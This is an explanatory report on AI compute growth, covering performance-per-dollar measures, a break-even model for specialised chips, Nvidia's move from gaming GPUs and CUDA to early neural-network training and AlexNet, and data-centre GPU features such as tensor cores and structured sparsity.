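# Specialised chip markets and performance per dollar as drivers of AI compute growth: GPUs, TPUs and ASICs

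## What performance per dollar measures, and when a specialised chip pays for itself

AI compute is the total computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Training uses data to set a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the trained network. Both require huge amounts of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does in a second.

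AI compute grows because buyers spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat performance per dollar as the rate at which investment converts into available operations. That rate improves partly because of smaller transistors, which help every kind of chip, and partly because of specialised chips, many of which were developed for customers with no interest in neural networks. Video game players paid for the development of the graphics processing unit (GPU). Cryptocurrency miners bought GPUs in bulk and later wanted chips made for mining, and carmakers wanted computers that could steer cars. Google and Amazon now design chips for their own data centres.

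### Why neural networks suit specialised chips

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes each output number as a weighted sum, multiplying every input by its own weight and adding the products. If the weights are written as a table with one row per output, the layer multiplies a matrix (the table) by a vector (the list). When the layer processes many words or images at once, the inputs form a matrix too. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes 2mkn operations, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), since each of the mn results needs k multiplications and about as many additions. The paper's operation count for a layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, includes only matrix multiplications.

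The other steps involve almost no arithmetic but still take time. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed a layer of the language model BERT on Nvidia's V100 GPU. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went on small jobs between multiplications, such as rescaling the numbers, during which the chip mostly waits for data from memory. A chip that did the multiplications instantly would have finished the layer only about 2.6 times as fast.

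Still, matrix multiplication is close to an ideal job for specialised hardware. No entry of the result depends on any other entry, so thousands of arithmetic units can work in parallel. The order in which the chip needs its data is fixed before the calculation starts. The chip also uses each number many times after fetching it. When it multiplies two square matrices of 4,096 rows, at two bytes per number, it does about 1,400 operations for every byte it reads or writes. Almost no other algorithm has such a high ratio, according to *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind guide to running language models on Google's chips.

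Neural networks also work with low-precision numbers. Scientific computing often uses 64 or 32 bits per number, while a network usually trains well with 16 and can often run with fewer. Using fewer bits allows smaller multiplier circuits and reduces memory traffic. Norman Jouppi, one of the engineers behind Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), gives an example in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025). Google's software already stored values in a 16-bit format, so the team fed 16-bit numbers to the multipliers, added the products at 32 bits, and got the same results from less hardware.

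*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) lists the properties that make a job worth a specialised chip: parallel work, regular timing, few memory accesses and low precision. Bank databases lack the first two. Customers' requests arrive unpredictably, and handling them in parallel is dangerous because two withdrawals of $100 from an account holding $125 must not both go through. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that no specialised chip for transactions is in wide use, even though the market would easily be large enough.

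Chips differ in how much freedom they give the programmer. A central processing unit (CPU) can run any software, but this flexibility requires it to fetch values from memory and store the result for each calculation. Jouppi notes that in a matrix multiplication, most of a CPU's energy goes to control circuits and moving numbers rather than to arithmetic. A GPU is also programmable, but most software cannot run on it, and it is fast only on programs that split into many similar calculations. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server CPU that handles 28 calculations in parallel with an Nvidia P100 GPU that handles 3,584, at about a third of the CPU's clock speed.

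An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) does one task or a narrow family of tasks, but some ASICs are more flexible than others. A Bitcoin mining chip computes a single function and cannot be reprogrammed. The TPU is also an ASIC, but it can run different programs as long as they consist of the matrix and vector arithmetic that neural networks need. *How to Think About TPUs* describes it as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. The core contains a grid of 128 × 128 or 256 × 256 units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip loads the weights into the grid and then streams the data through it, and each unit passes its result directly to its neighbour. The grid needs no access to memory until the finished sums come out, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. According to Jouppi, each fetched number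 is used more than a hundred times, and the energy overhead per operation falls by a factor of more than ten.

According to a slide from Stanford's CS149 course (2025), a GPU is roughly 10 times as efficient as a CPU, a TPU about 20 times, and a fixed-function ASIC 100 to 1,000 times, at a design cost of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. These are teaching figures, too rough to rely on heavily. But the gain from CPU to GPU is about tenfold, while the gain from GPU to TPU is only about twofold, which matters a good deal for whether a custom AI chip can earn back its cost.

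### Three versions of performance per dollar

The simplest measure of performance per dollar divides a chip's peak speed by its purchase price. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prices Nvidia's B200 GPU at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. That is 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or about $18 per trillion FLOP/s, compared with $92 for the V100 of 2017. The fitted price of 16-bit speed falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 43% more speed each year.

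Nvidia often quotes a "sparse" peak speed, which a chip reaches only if it can skip a fixed share of zeros in the data. The peak for ordinary "dense" work is half that, so comparing one maker's sparse figure with another's dense figure gives a result that is off by a factor of two. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) converts the sparse figure for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. The specification lists 360,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the dense peak is 180,000 trillion for the rack, or 2,500 trillion per GPU.

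Measured performance per dollar also depends on the number format. If Zheng and colleagues rate each GPU at the lowest precision it supports, the price of speed falls by 41% a year instead of 30%. Some of that extra progress comes from counting smaller operations, since multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes less work than multiplying two 16-bit ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, therefore multiplies speed by bit width before dividing by price. The B200 at 16 bits then scores 2,250 trillion × 16 ÷ 40,000, or 9 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. If the same chip does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, its score is unchanged. On this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025.

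Which of the two measures is fairer depends on the user. If a network works just as well in 8 bits as in 16, its user gets twice as much done by switching to 8, and the bit-width measure doesn't count that gain. Users who need 16 bits don't benefit from the faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Both versions rate a chip at a speed it seldom reaches. What a buyer finally gets is computation delivered over the chip's life:

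FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in service ÷ purchase price

If the $40,000 chip, with its peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, runs at 40% of that peak for four years, it performs 900 trillion operations a second for 126 million seconds, or about 1.1 × 10^23 in total. That is about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of purchase price.

The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain number in that calculation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines this measure, called model FLOPs utilisation, as the useful arithmetic a network needs per token (a word or piece of a word), times the tokens processed per second, divided by the chip's peak speed in the number format used. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained at 38–43% on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own cost estimates. The *Beam Model Technical Report*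 (2026) gives a lower figure for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300, where utilisation settled at 21%, or 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. At 21%, the chip in the example delivers only 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a drop that would take nearly two years of falling chip prices to offset.

Inference can be even worse. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) distinguishes compute-bound work, where arithmetic takes up the time, from memory-bound work, where the chip waits for data. A language model that writes for a single user, one token at a time, multiplies its weight matrices by a vector. It reads two bytes for each 16-bit weight and does two operations with it, so the ratio drops from 1,400 operations per byte to about one, and a faster multiplier would barely help. Serving many users together reverses much of that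 drop.

The choice of price can change a comparison as much as the choice of speed measure. A chip's purchase price leaves out the server around it, the network and the electricity. Google's engineers judged their first TPU by performance per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes power over the chip's lifetime. A purchase price also includes the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips and the cost to Google of procuring its own from its manufacturing partners, so part of the gap comes from a difference in profit margin rather than engineering.

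### The break-even model

The fixed cost of designing a chip and preparing it for production is the same whether the factory then makes a thousand or a million. Intel, which by one estimate sold about 400 million processors in 2015, could spread this cost over many chips. Specialised chips usually sell in smaller numbers, so each one carries more of it. Thompson and Spanuth asked how much demand there must be for a specialised chip before its speed makes up for this higher cost.

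They compare one specialised chip with a series of general-purpose processors that costs the same in total. The specialised chip is faster on the day of purchase and stays at that speed. The other buyer starts slower but keeps replacing the old processor with a better one. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more work over the whole period, which means

Ps × T ≥ ∫₀ᵀ Pu × e^(rt) dt

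Solving the integral and dividing both sides by Pu × T gives the break-even condition:

Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT), with r = ln(1 + λ) and T = (m/2)(1 + F/(κN))

- Ps is the speed of the specialised chip and Pu the speed of the general-purpose processor on sale at the start, so Ps/Pu is the speed-up.
- λ is the yearly improvement in the general-purpose processor's performance per dollar. r is the same growth in continuous form, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), ln is the natural logarithm, and t is the time in years since the purchase.
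- T is the length of the comparison in years: how long the price of one specialised chip would keep a buyer supplied with general-purpose processors.
- m is how many years a buyer keeps each general-purpose processor.
- F is the fixed design cost of the specialised chip, N the number of them made, and κ the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind.

The expression for T comes from the two prices. Each specialised chip costs κ to make, plus F/N, its share of the design cost. Intel's accounts suggested that fixed and manufacturing costs were about equal for general-purpose processors, so each of those costs about 2κ in total. If both sellers add the same markup, it cancels out of the price ratio, and one specialised chip costs as much as (κ + F/N)/(2κ) general-purpose ones, each of which lasts m years.

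Thompson and Spanuth set κ at $50, F at $30 million (for an older manufacturing process) and m at four years. For λ they used US government price statistics: 48% a year in 2000–2004, when general-purpose processors improved fastest, and 8% in 2008–2013. They arrived at these minimum volumes:

| Speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
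| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

(For the last figure, the formula gives a value closer to 84,000.) In the tenfold case, for example, spreading the design cost over 167,000 chips adds $180 to each, so a specialised chip costs $230, compared with $100 for a general-purpose one. The price of one specialised chip would therefore buy 2.3 general-purpose processors, enough for 9.2 years. If general-purpose processors improve by 48% a year, their speed rises about 37-fold in that time and averages ten times the starting level, which matches what the specialised chip offers from the first day. If progress slows to 8% a year, the general-purpose buyer takes far longer to catch up, and a much smaller market can pay for the specialised design.

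The threshold depends on F and κ only through their ratio. Write T* for the period at which a given speed-up just breaks even. T* follows from the speed-up and λ alone, and solving the formula for T gives the minimum volume

N* = (F/κ) ÷ (2T*/m − 1)

The volumes in the table are proportional to F/κ. Thompson and Spanuth's inputs make this ratio 600,000. With the $80 million they quote for a leading-edge chip in 2018, it would be 1.6 million, and the 27,000 in the table would become about 72,000. A higher manufacturing cost per chip lowers the ratio. For example, a hypothetical data-centre accelerator (a chip that takes over heavy calculation from the general-purpose processor) might cost $500 million to design and $5,000 to make. Its ratio would be 100,000, so it would need only a sixth of the volumes in the table, despite the far larger design cost. With λ at 48%, a chip less than about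 1.5 times as fast as its rival never pays for itself, whatever the volume.

The derivation's biggest omission is profit. Equal markups cancel out, but real markups are seldom equal, and Nvidia's are high. If the markup on the general-purpose chip is twice that on the specialised chip, T halves for any given volume, and the threshold for a twofold speed-up at 48% a year falls from about 1,000,000 chips to about 270,000. A company that designs a chip for its own use is in roughly this position, because it pays itself no margin.

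The number of chips needed to break even also depends on what the custom chip competes with. Thompson and Spanuth had CPUs in mind, but a new AI chip competes with GPUs, whose performance per dollar improves by 43% a year on Zheng and colleagues' trend, almost as fast as CPUs improved at their best. If a custom chip is twice as good as a GPU, as the Stanford slide would suggest for the TPU, breaking even takes close to 800,000 chips at the original ratio of F to κ. It takes about 130,000 with the imaginary accelerator's ratio, and about 40,000 if the GPU seller also charges double the markup. The case for a custom AI chip therefore probably depends more on avoiding the seller's margin and on very large orders than on a great technical lead.

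The formula also leaves out a chip's lifespan. At 27,000 chips, T is about 46 years, and no data centre keeps a chip that long. If both kinds of chip last four years and the work can be spread over several general-purpose processors at once, a specialised chip that is ten times faster breaks even at ten times the price. Reaching that price takes about 32,000 chips, which is close to the original answer. A chip that is only twice as fast needs 200,000, well above the 81,000 in the table, so the low threshold for modest speed-ups is the least reliable of the results.

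Software is another cost, which Thompson and Spanuth add to F. At their estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office, with some 45 million lines, costs about $500 million. Users who have paid to rewrite their software once are slow to move back. The risk that the calculation itself changes is harder to put into a formula. Austin and colleagues point out that chip designers must bet on what algorithms will look like when the first chips arrive, often two to three years later. The TPU, for example, would have been an expensive mistake if neural networks had moved away from matrix multiplication.

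### What can be turned to neural networks

All of this assumes that AI users pay all of F. Often someone else has already paid it, and the question is then how much of that investment can be redirected to neural networks. This reorientation can involve the finished chip, the design and its team, or the site and its supply contracts.

Moving a finished chip to AI is by far the cheapest option, because its first market has covered the design cost and the AI user pays only the ordinary price plus the cost of new software. If a graphics card costs the same as a general-purpose processor, runs a program ten times as fast and requires $1 million of code rewriting, the break-even volume drops from 27,000 chips to fewer than a thousand, assuming general-purpose processors improve at 8% a year. But the chip must be practical to program. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went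 into the PlayStation 3 game console in 2006, and its line ended three years later, partly because it was so hard to program. GPUs were similarly hard to program until special languages, above all Nvidia's CUDA, made them easier to use.

The makers of a chip that is useless for neural networks may still be able to design a useful one. Engineers who have designed one fast parallel chip know how to design another, and they can reuse blocks of circuitry, design software and their relationship with a foundry, a company such as TSMC that manufactures chips for other firms. The new chip still needs its own design budget and years of work, so reusing earlier work lowers F but doesn't eliminate it.

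The owner of a Bitcoin mine can replace the mining machines with GPUs and keep using the land, grid connection and electricity contract, even though the machines themselves can't be repurposed. A firm that has reserved production capacity at a foundry can likewise have a different chip made there, if the terms allow. Reusing a site or a reservation can bring GPUs into service sooner, though it doesn't make them cheaper to buy. The time saved is worth a lot when new power connections take years and the price of 16-bit performance falls by 30% a year.

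## Gaming graphics cards, 1999 to 2012: how players paid for the first neural-network accelerators

The first widely used accelerators for neural networks were graphics cards made for the video game market. These cards had fast parallel chips, and researchers could buy them in shops. In 2004 researchers used them to run one small network faster, and by 2012 the winners of the leading image-recognition contest were using them to train their network.

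### From fixed functions to CUDA

A game describes a scene as triangles. For each frame, the graphics chip calculates where the corners of every triangle (the vertices) fall on the screen. It then colours each pixel inside the triangle, often by looking up the colour in a texture, an image stored in the card's memory. Each pixel's colour can be calculated without waiting for its neighbours' colours, so the chip can work on many pixels at once. In 1999, when Nvidia introduced the term GPU, the circuits could follow only a fixed sequence of these steps. Programmers could choose the triangles, textures and settings but couldn't supply a new formula, so the chip was of little use outside graphics.

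In 2001, graphics chips gained programmable shaders, which are short programs that the chip runs once for every vertex or pixel. The number computed for a pixel could now be the result of any short calculation, not just a colour. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, traced the company's path into general computing to this step in a keynote transcribed by Nvidia (2026).

The next obstacle was precision, because a screen needs only about 8 bits for each colour component, and the rounding errors of such short numbers accumulate in a long sum. Nvidia therefore gave its shaders 32-bit floating-point arithmetic compatible with the standard that CPUs follow. Huang recalls in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* that researchers working on other parallel processors then discovered the GPU, because they could now try out software they had written for CPUs. Nvidia also added Cg, a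 version of the programming language C for writing shaders.

Until 2006, Nvidia's chips had one set of circuits for vertices and another for pixels, and a scene that kept one set busy could leave the other idle. The GeForce 8 series of gaming chips replaced both with a single pool of identical cores. Games gained because the chip could shift cores to whichever job needed them. Non-graphics programs gained even more because they could now use all the cores for the same calculation. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes the GeForce GTX 280, which had 240 such cores in 30 groups of eight.

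The last step was CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and released in 2007. According to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), the only way to program a GPU before CUDA was to translate the problem into graphics operations. Brook, an earlier language, was designed to hide those operations from programmers, and it sent calculations to the shaders of chips from both Nvidia and its rival ATI. Nvidia hired Brook's creator, Ian Buck, to develop what became CUDA (The Next Platform, *Nvidia Research*, 2025).

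CUDA is a C-like language and the circuitry to support it. The programmer writes an ordinary function, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it at once. Copies in the same group can share numbers through 16 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory, which pixel shaders couldn't do. Sharing helps a lot with matrix multiplication, where many copies need the same rows and columns.

### Who paid for it

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, quotes a development cost of $30–80 million for a new chip. Spread over ten million graphics cards, that comes to $3–8 each, but a laboratory that orders a thousand chips would pay $30,000–80,000 for each one. Several groups built special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s anyway. Hooker names HipNet-1 and an analog chip from 1991 as promising designs that didn't last, because every new version needed custom silicon and there were no consumer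 sales to spread the expense over.

Games provided that market, and Huang decided to use it to spread CUDA. As he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, developers write software for machines that many people already own. Nvidia was selling millions of GeForce chips a year, so it put CUDA into all of them "whether customers use it or not". Huang says this raised costs by 50% when Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold) was 35%. The added cost consumed all of the gross profit, and Nvidia's market value fell from $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion. Huang says the decision took a decade to pay off.

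For a single product, the cost figures fit together. At a 35% margin, $100 of sales costs $65 to supply. Raise that by half and it becomes $97.50, which leaves almost nothing. But the company as a whole reported nothing close to this in Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to US regulators. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2008 is roughly the calendar year 2007.)

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Net result | Gross margin | GeForce business, share of revenue | Research and development, share of revenue |
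|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4.10 billion | $798 million profit | 45.6% | 61% | 16.9% |
| 2009 | $3.42 billion | $30 million loss | 34.3% | 56% | 25.0% |
| 2010 | $3.33 billion | $68 million loss | 35.4% | 53% | 27.3% |

The timing doesn't fit either. The first cards with CUDA circuitry went on sale towards the end of fiscal 2007, when Nvidia made a profit of $449 million on revenue of $3.07 billion. In fiscal 2008, the first full year of sales, revenue rose by a third and profit by more than three-quarters. If GeForce chips accounted for 61% of the company's costs that year, in line with their share of revenue, and CUDA had already raised those costs by half, Nvidia's gross margin without CUDA would have been about 57%, higher than in any year from fiscal 2008 to 2012. That seems unlikely. Perhaps the 50% applied only to certain chips, or Huang has confused the cost of CUDA with the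 troubles of the following year.

In July 2008 Nvidia announced that some of its notebook chips were failing at unusually high rates because of weak packaging material. The repairs cost it $189 million in fiscal 2009, after insurance, and another $96 million in fiscal 2010. The fiscal 2009 charge equalled 5.5% of that year's revenue and accounts for about half of the fall in gross margin from 45.6% to 34.3%. GeForce revenue also dropped by 24% in fiscal 2009, as buyers moved from desktops to notebooks and towards cheaper products, competitors took market share, and the recession cut demand sharply in the last quarter.

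The underlying business stayed profitable. Without one-off charges and stock-based pay, Nvidia earned $303 million in fiscal 2009, compared with $919 million the year before, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA reports Q4 fiscal'09 financial results* (2009). The $99 million operating loss in fiscal 2010 was due to a separate charge of $140 million, which Nvidia booked when it bought back employees' stock options that year.

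Nvidia's market value did fall, but less than Huang remembers. The lowest share price in the annual report is $5.75, in the winter of 2008–09. With about 548 million shares, the company was worth $3.2 billion, twice Huang's figure. The shares gained 19% from January 2007 to January 2008, when CUDA was already on the market, then lost 69% over the next year, while an index of semiconductor companies lost 40%. Investors may have disliked the spending on CUDA, but the defective chips and the recession explain the timing much better.

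None of this refutes Huang's central claim that Nvidia put costly circuitry into a consumer product whose buyers had no use for it. But players may not have paid for that circuitry. Huang says they would pay only a certain price, whatever the chip cost to make. If so, Nvidia's shareholders bore the extra cost of CUDA through lower profits, while players paid for everything else that made the chip worth using. The burden was also temporary. By fiscal 2012 Nvidia reported a gross margin of 51.4%, with CUDA still on its gaming cards. Part of that improvement came from patent licences, for which Intel had agreed in the meantime to pay $1.5 billion over six years.

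Nvidia's commitment is clearer in its research spending. Between fiscal 2008 and 2010, its revenue fell by 19% while its research and development budget rose from about $690 million to about $910 million. The GeForce business brought in more than half of revenue throughout, though that share includes chips for ordinary PCs and so somewhat overstates gaming. The division that sold Tesla cards for scientific computing and graphics cards for professional workstations brought in 15% in fiscal 2010. In one quarter in early 2014, data centres brought in $57 million, about 5% of sales, according to The Next Platform, when Nvidia was spending $337 million a quarter on research and development. In a more recent quarter, GeForce cards earned $3.7 billion, while AI accelerators and server hardware earned more than $62 billion, according to heise online's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

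### How researchers turned the cards to neural networks

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, wanted to find text in images quickly. Their network used a small window around each pixel to classify whether the pixel was part of a letter. People usually sped this up by building special hardware, but Oh and Jung considered that somewhat expensive, so they used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro gaming card.

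To run a neural network on an early gaming graphics card, programmers had to express the calculation as drawing an image. They stored the network's weights as one texture and a large batch of inputs as another, then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. Each pixel of the rectangle stood for one entry in the product of the two matrices. The shader for that pixel multiplied a row of the first texture by a column of the second and wrote the sum where the colour would normally go. Another drawing pass applied the network's threshold function.

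The card was about 20 times as fast as a CPU and gave almost the same results. Preparing the textures took 88% of its time, and the matrix multiplication only 6%. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network they had already trained, which is much less work than training one. *Implementing NN on GPU* (Gauntt, 2010) describes another pre-CUDA project, which combined graphics commands with hand-tuned assembly code and depended on specific hardware.

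After CUDA came out, researchers could program graphics cards without writing their calculations as drawing operations. Jung was among those who switched to it, in *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008). A year later Raina and colleagues at Stanford trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time, on a GTX 280 with 1 gigabyte of memory. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running well-optimised software, with the largest gains on the largest networks. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on the CPU. For a four-layer network with 100 million weights, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. The earlier deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues listed had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

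The main difficulty was moving data. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the GPU spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. The rest went on copying numbers between the computer's memory and the card. Raina and colleagues solved this by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples over in large batches. This meant the network had to fit in the card's memory.

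Their paper measured speed but didn't test whether a bigger network would beat the methods then in favour. Cireşan and colleagues, in Switzerland, tested that a year later, also on a GTX 280. They used the plainest kind of network and a training algorithm from decades earlier. Their best network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on slightly distorted copies of the 60,000 training images. Its error rate on the 10,000 test digits was 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best previous method. The GPU ran the main training steps 40 times as fast as a CPU, which would have needed up to half a year for the same run.

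Four fewer errors in 10,000 digits is weak evidence that the network was better. The more interesting result is that an old, simple method matched much more elaborate ones just by running on a gaming card. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) then reported that a committee of several such networks reduced the error to 0.31%.

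MNIST was already nearly solved, so improvements there could persuade only so many people. The ImageNet contest was much harder. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right category wasn't among its top five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. If a CPU was again about 40 times slower, it would have needed at least 200 days. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*. Krizhevsky and colleagues said that the memory of current GPUs and the training time they would tolerate limited the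 network's size.

AlexNet's decisive result came 11 years after the first programmable shader, eight years after Oh and Jung's experiment and five years after the release of CUDA. For more than half of those 11 years, there was no practical way to program the chip. Within two years of CUDA's release, Raina and colleagues had trained a network with 100 million weights. The remaining three-year delay probably had less to do with chips, although the GTX 580 was faster and had more memory. AlexNet also needed over a million labelled photographs, and researchers willing to pursue a method that most of the field had given up on.

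### Luck or an installed base

A research idea wins what Hooker calls the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Deep neural networks are her main example. Researchers had described the training algorithm and the convolutional networks used for images by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three more decades to accept them widely. During that time, ordinary computers had CPUs, which were bad at multiplying large matrices, and much of the specialised AI hardware suited programs based on logical rules. A chip made for video games then turned out to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

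Huang explains it differently. On the podcast he said the most important part of a computing architecture is its installed base, the number of machines already in use. Intel's x86 processors were inelegant but beat many better designs because so many people owned them. Nvidia wanted the same advantage for CUDA, so it put CUDA on every GeForce card, wrote books and taught classes. By early 2010, according to Nvidia, more than 300 universities were teaching CUDA. Many scientists already had a gaming PC, so they could learn to program a parallel computer without asking anyone for money.

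Oh and Jung's experiment supports Hooker, since it worked on an ATI card without CUDA. Graphics chips already suited neural networks, and Nvidia was not their only maker. But the later experiments support Huang, since Raina's group, Cireşan's group and the AlexNet team all used GeForce cards, although ATI was still selling gaming chips. Without CUDA, someone would probably still have trained a large network on a GPU eventually, perhaps with a successor to Brook. It might have taken several more years, but Hooker warns that such counterfactuals are hard to judge.

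Nvidia also wasn't building its installed base for neural networks. In 2010 it told investors about uses of CUDA such as molecular simulation, medical imaging, oil exploration and financial modelling. Huang has said the plan was to put CUDA everywhere and "eventually something amazing will happen". Nvidia's research division took up machine learning only in 2011, after its head, Bill Dally, had breakfast with Andrew Ng of Stanford, a co-author of the 2009 paper.

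Ng was then working on a Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to find cats in images from the internet. Dally thought that GPUs could do it with far fewer chips and assigned a programmer to help. By his account in The Next Platform, the new version ran faster on 48 GPUs than the original had on the CPUs. Hooker puts the number at four GPUs. Dally says the software grew into Nvidia's library for neural networks. So Nvidia deliberately prepared for some large new use of parallel computing, but was lucky that the use turned out to be neural networks.

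The hardware lottery may still be affecting which research ideas succeed. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects better than standard networks do. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same risk for text diffusion, an alternative to today's language models that could lose out for lack of efficient hardware. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware too, because the software they write creates a market for chips that run it well. AlexNet created such a market on a large scale, and Nvidia began to change its chips to suit the new customers.

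## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 2016 to 2026: a graphics chip redesigned for neural networks

In 2016, four years after AlexNet, Nvidia released the P100, a data-centre GPU with features that gamers had little use for, including circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by the MIT researchers Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), reports that earlier Nvidia GPUs could only emulate 16-bit numbers in software. Using shorter numbers therefore did not speed up calculations on those chips.

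The P100 was also the first Nvidia GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and exchange data with it over a very wide connection. The P100 could read 732 gigabytes a second, compared with at most 333 for the previous generation, which used ordinary graphics memory. HBM cost more, and at first it held less. The P100 had 16 gigabytes, compared with 32 on the older M10. Nvidia's gaming cards still use graphics memory.

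### A matrix unit inside a programmable chip

An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 added tensor cores, which do the same with small matrices. In one clock cycle, a tensor core takes three 4×4 matrices A, B and C and computes D = A × B + C. The entry in row i and column j of the result is

d_ij = a_i1 × b_1j + a_i2 × b_2j + a_i3 × b_3j + a_i4 × b_4j + c_ij

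If the first row of A is (1, 2, 0, 3), the first column of B is (2, 1, 5, 1) and the first entry of C is 10, then the first entry of D is 2 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 10 = 17. Each entry takes four multiplications and four additions, so all 16 entries take 128 FLOP.

Real matrices are far larger, so software cuts them into blocks. The tensor core multiplies one pair of blocks, adds the product to C and uses the result as C in the next step. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 1.1 billion of these operations, because the result has 1,024 × 1,024 blocks and each block takes 1,024 steps. The inputs have 16 bits per number, but the running total can have 32, which limits the build-up of rounding errors.

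Working in blocks saves a lot of energy. A chip doing 64 separate multiply-adds would fetch 128 numbers from A and B, while the tensor core fetches 32 and uses each four times. It also needs far fewer instructions. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives energy figures for an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its inputs uses 30, so 95% of the energy is overhead. A tensor core's matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, so overhead falls to 21% of the total. Each of its 64 multiply-adds uses 2.2 picojoules, including overhead, compared with 31.5 for a separate multiply-add.

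Nvidia put the tensor cores next to the ordinary cores. A program can multiply two matrices on the tensor cores, then rescale the result on the ordinary cores without sending it to another chip. This matters because the smaller operations between multiplications took 39% of the time in the BERT layer that Ivanov's group measured. Customers could also keep using their existing CUDA programs. The V100's peak speed was 125 trillion operations a second, about six times the P100's.

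Competitors took a few years to copy Nvidia's matrix units. In 2017 the V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's best data-centre GPU at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this lead is enough to make many customers switch, partly because AMD's software is still behind CUDA.

### Skipped zeros, shorter numbers and larger chips

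The A100 of 2020 introduced structured sparsity. Many weights in a trained network affect its output so little that a programmer can set them to zero. If every group of four neighbouring weights contains at least two zeros, the chip can store only the other two and their positions, select the matching inputs and skip the remaining multiplications, which doubles its peak speed. Zeros scattered at random don't help, because the chip would have to search for them.

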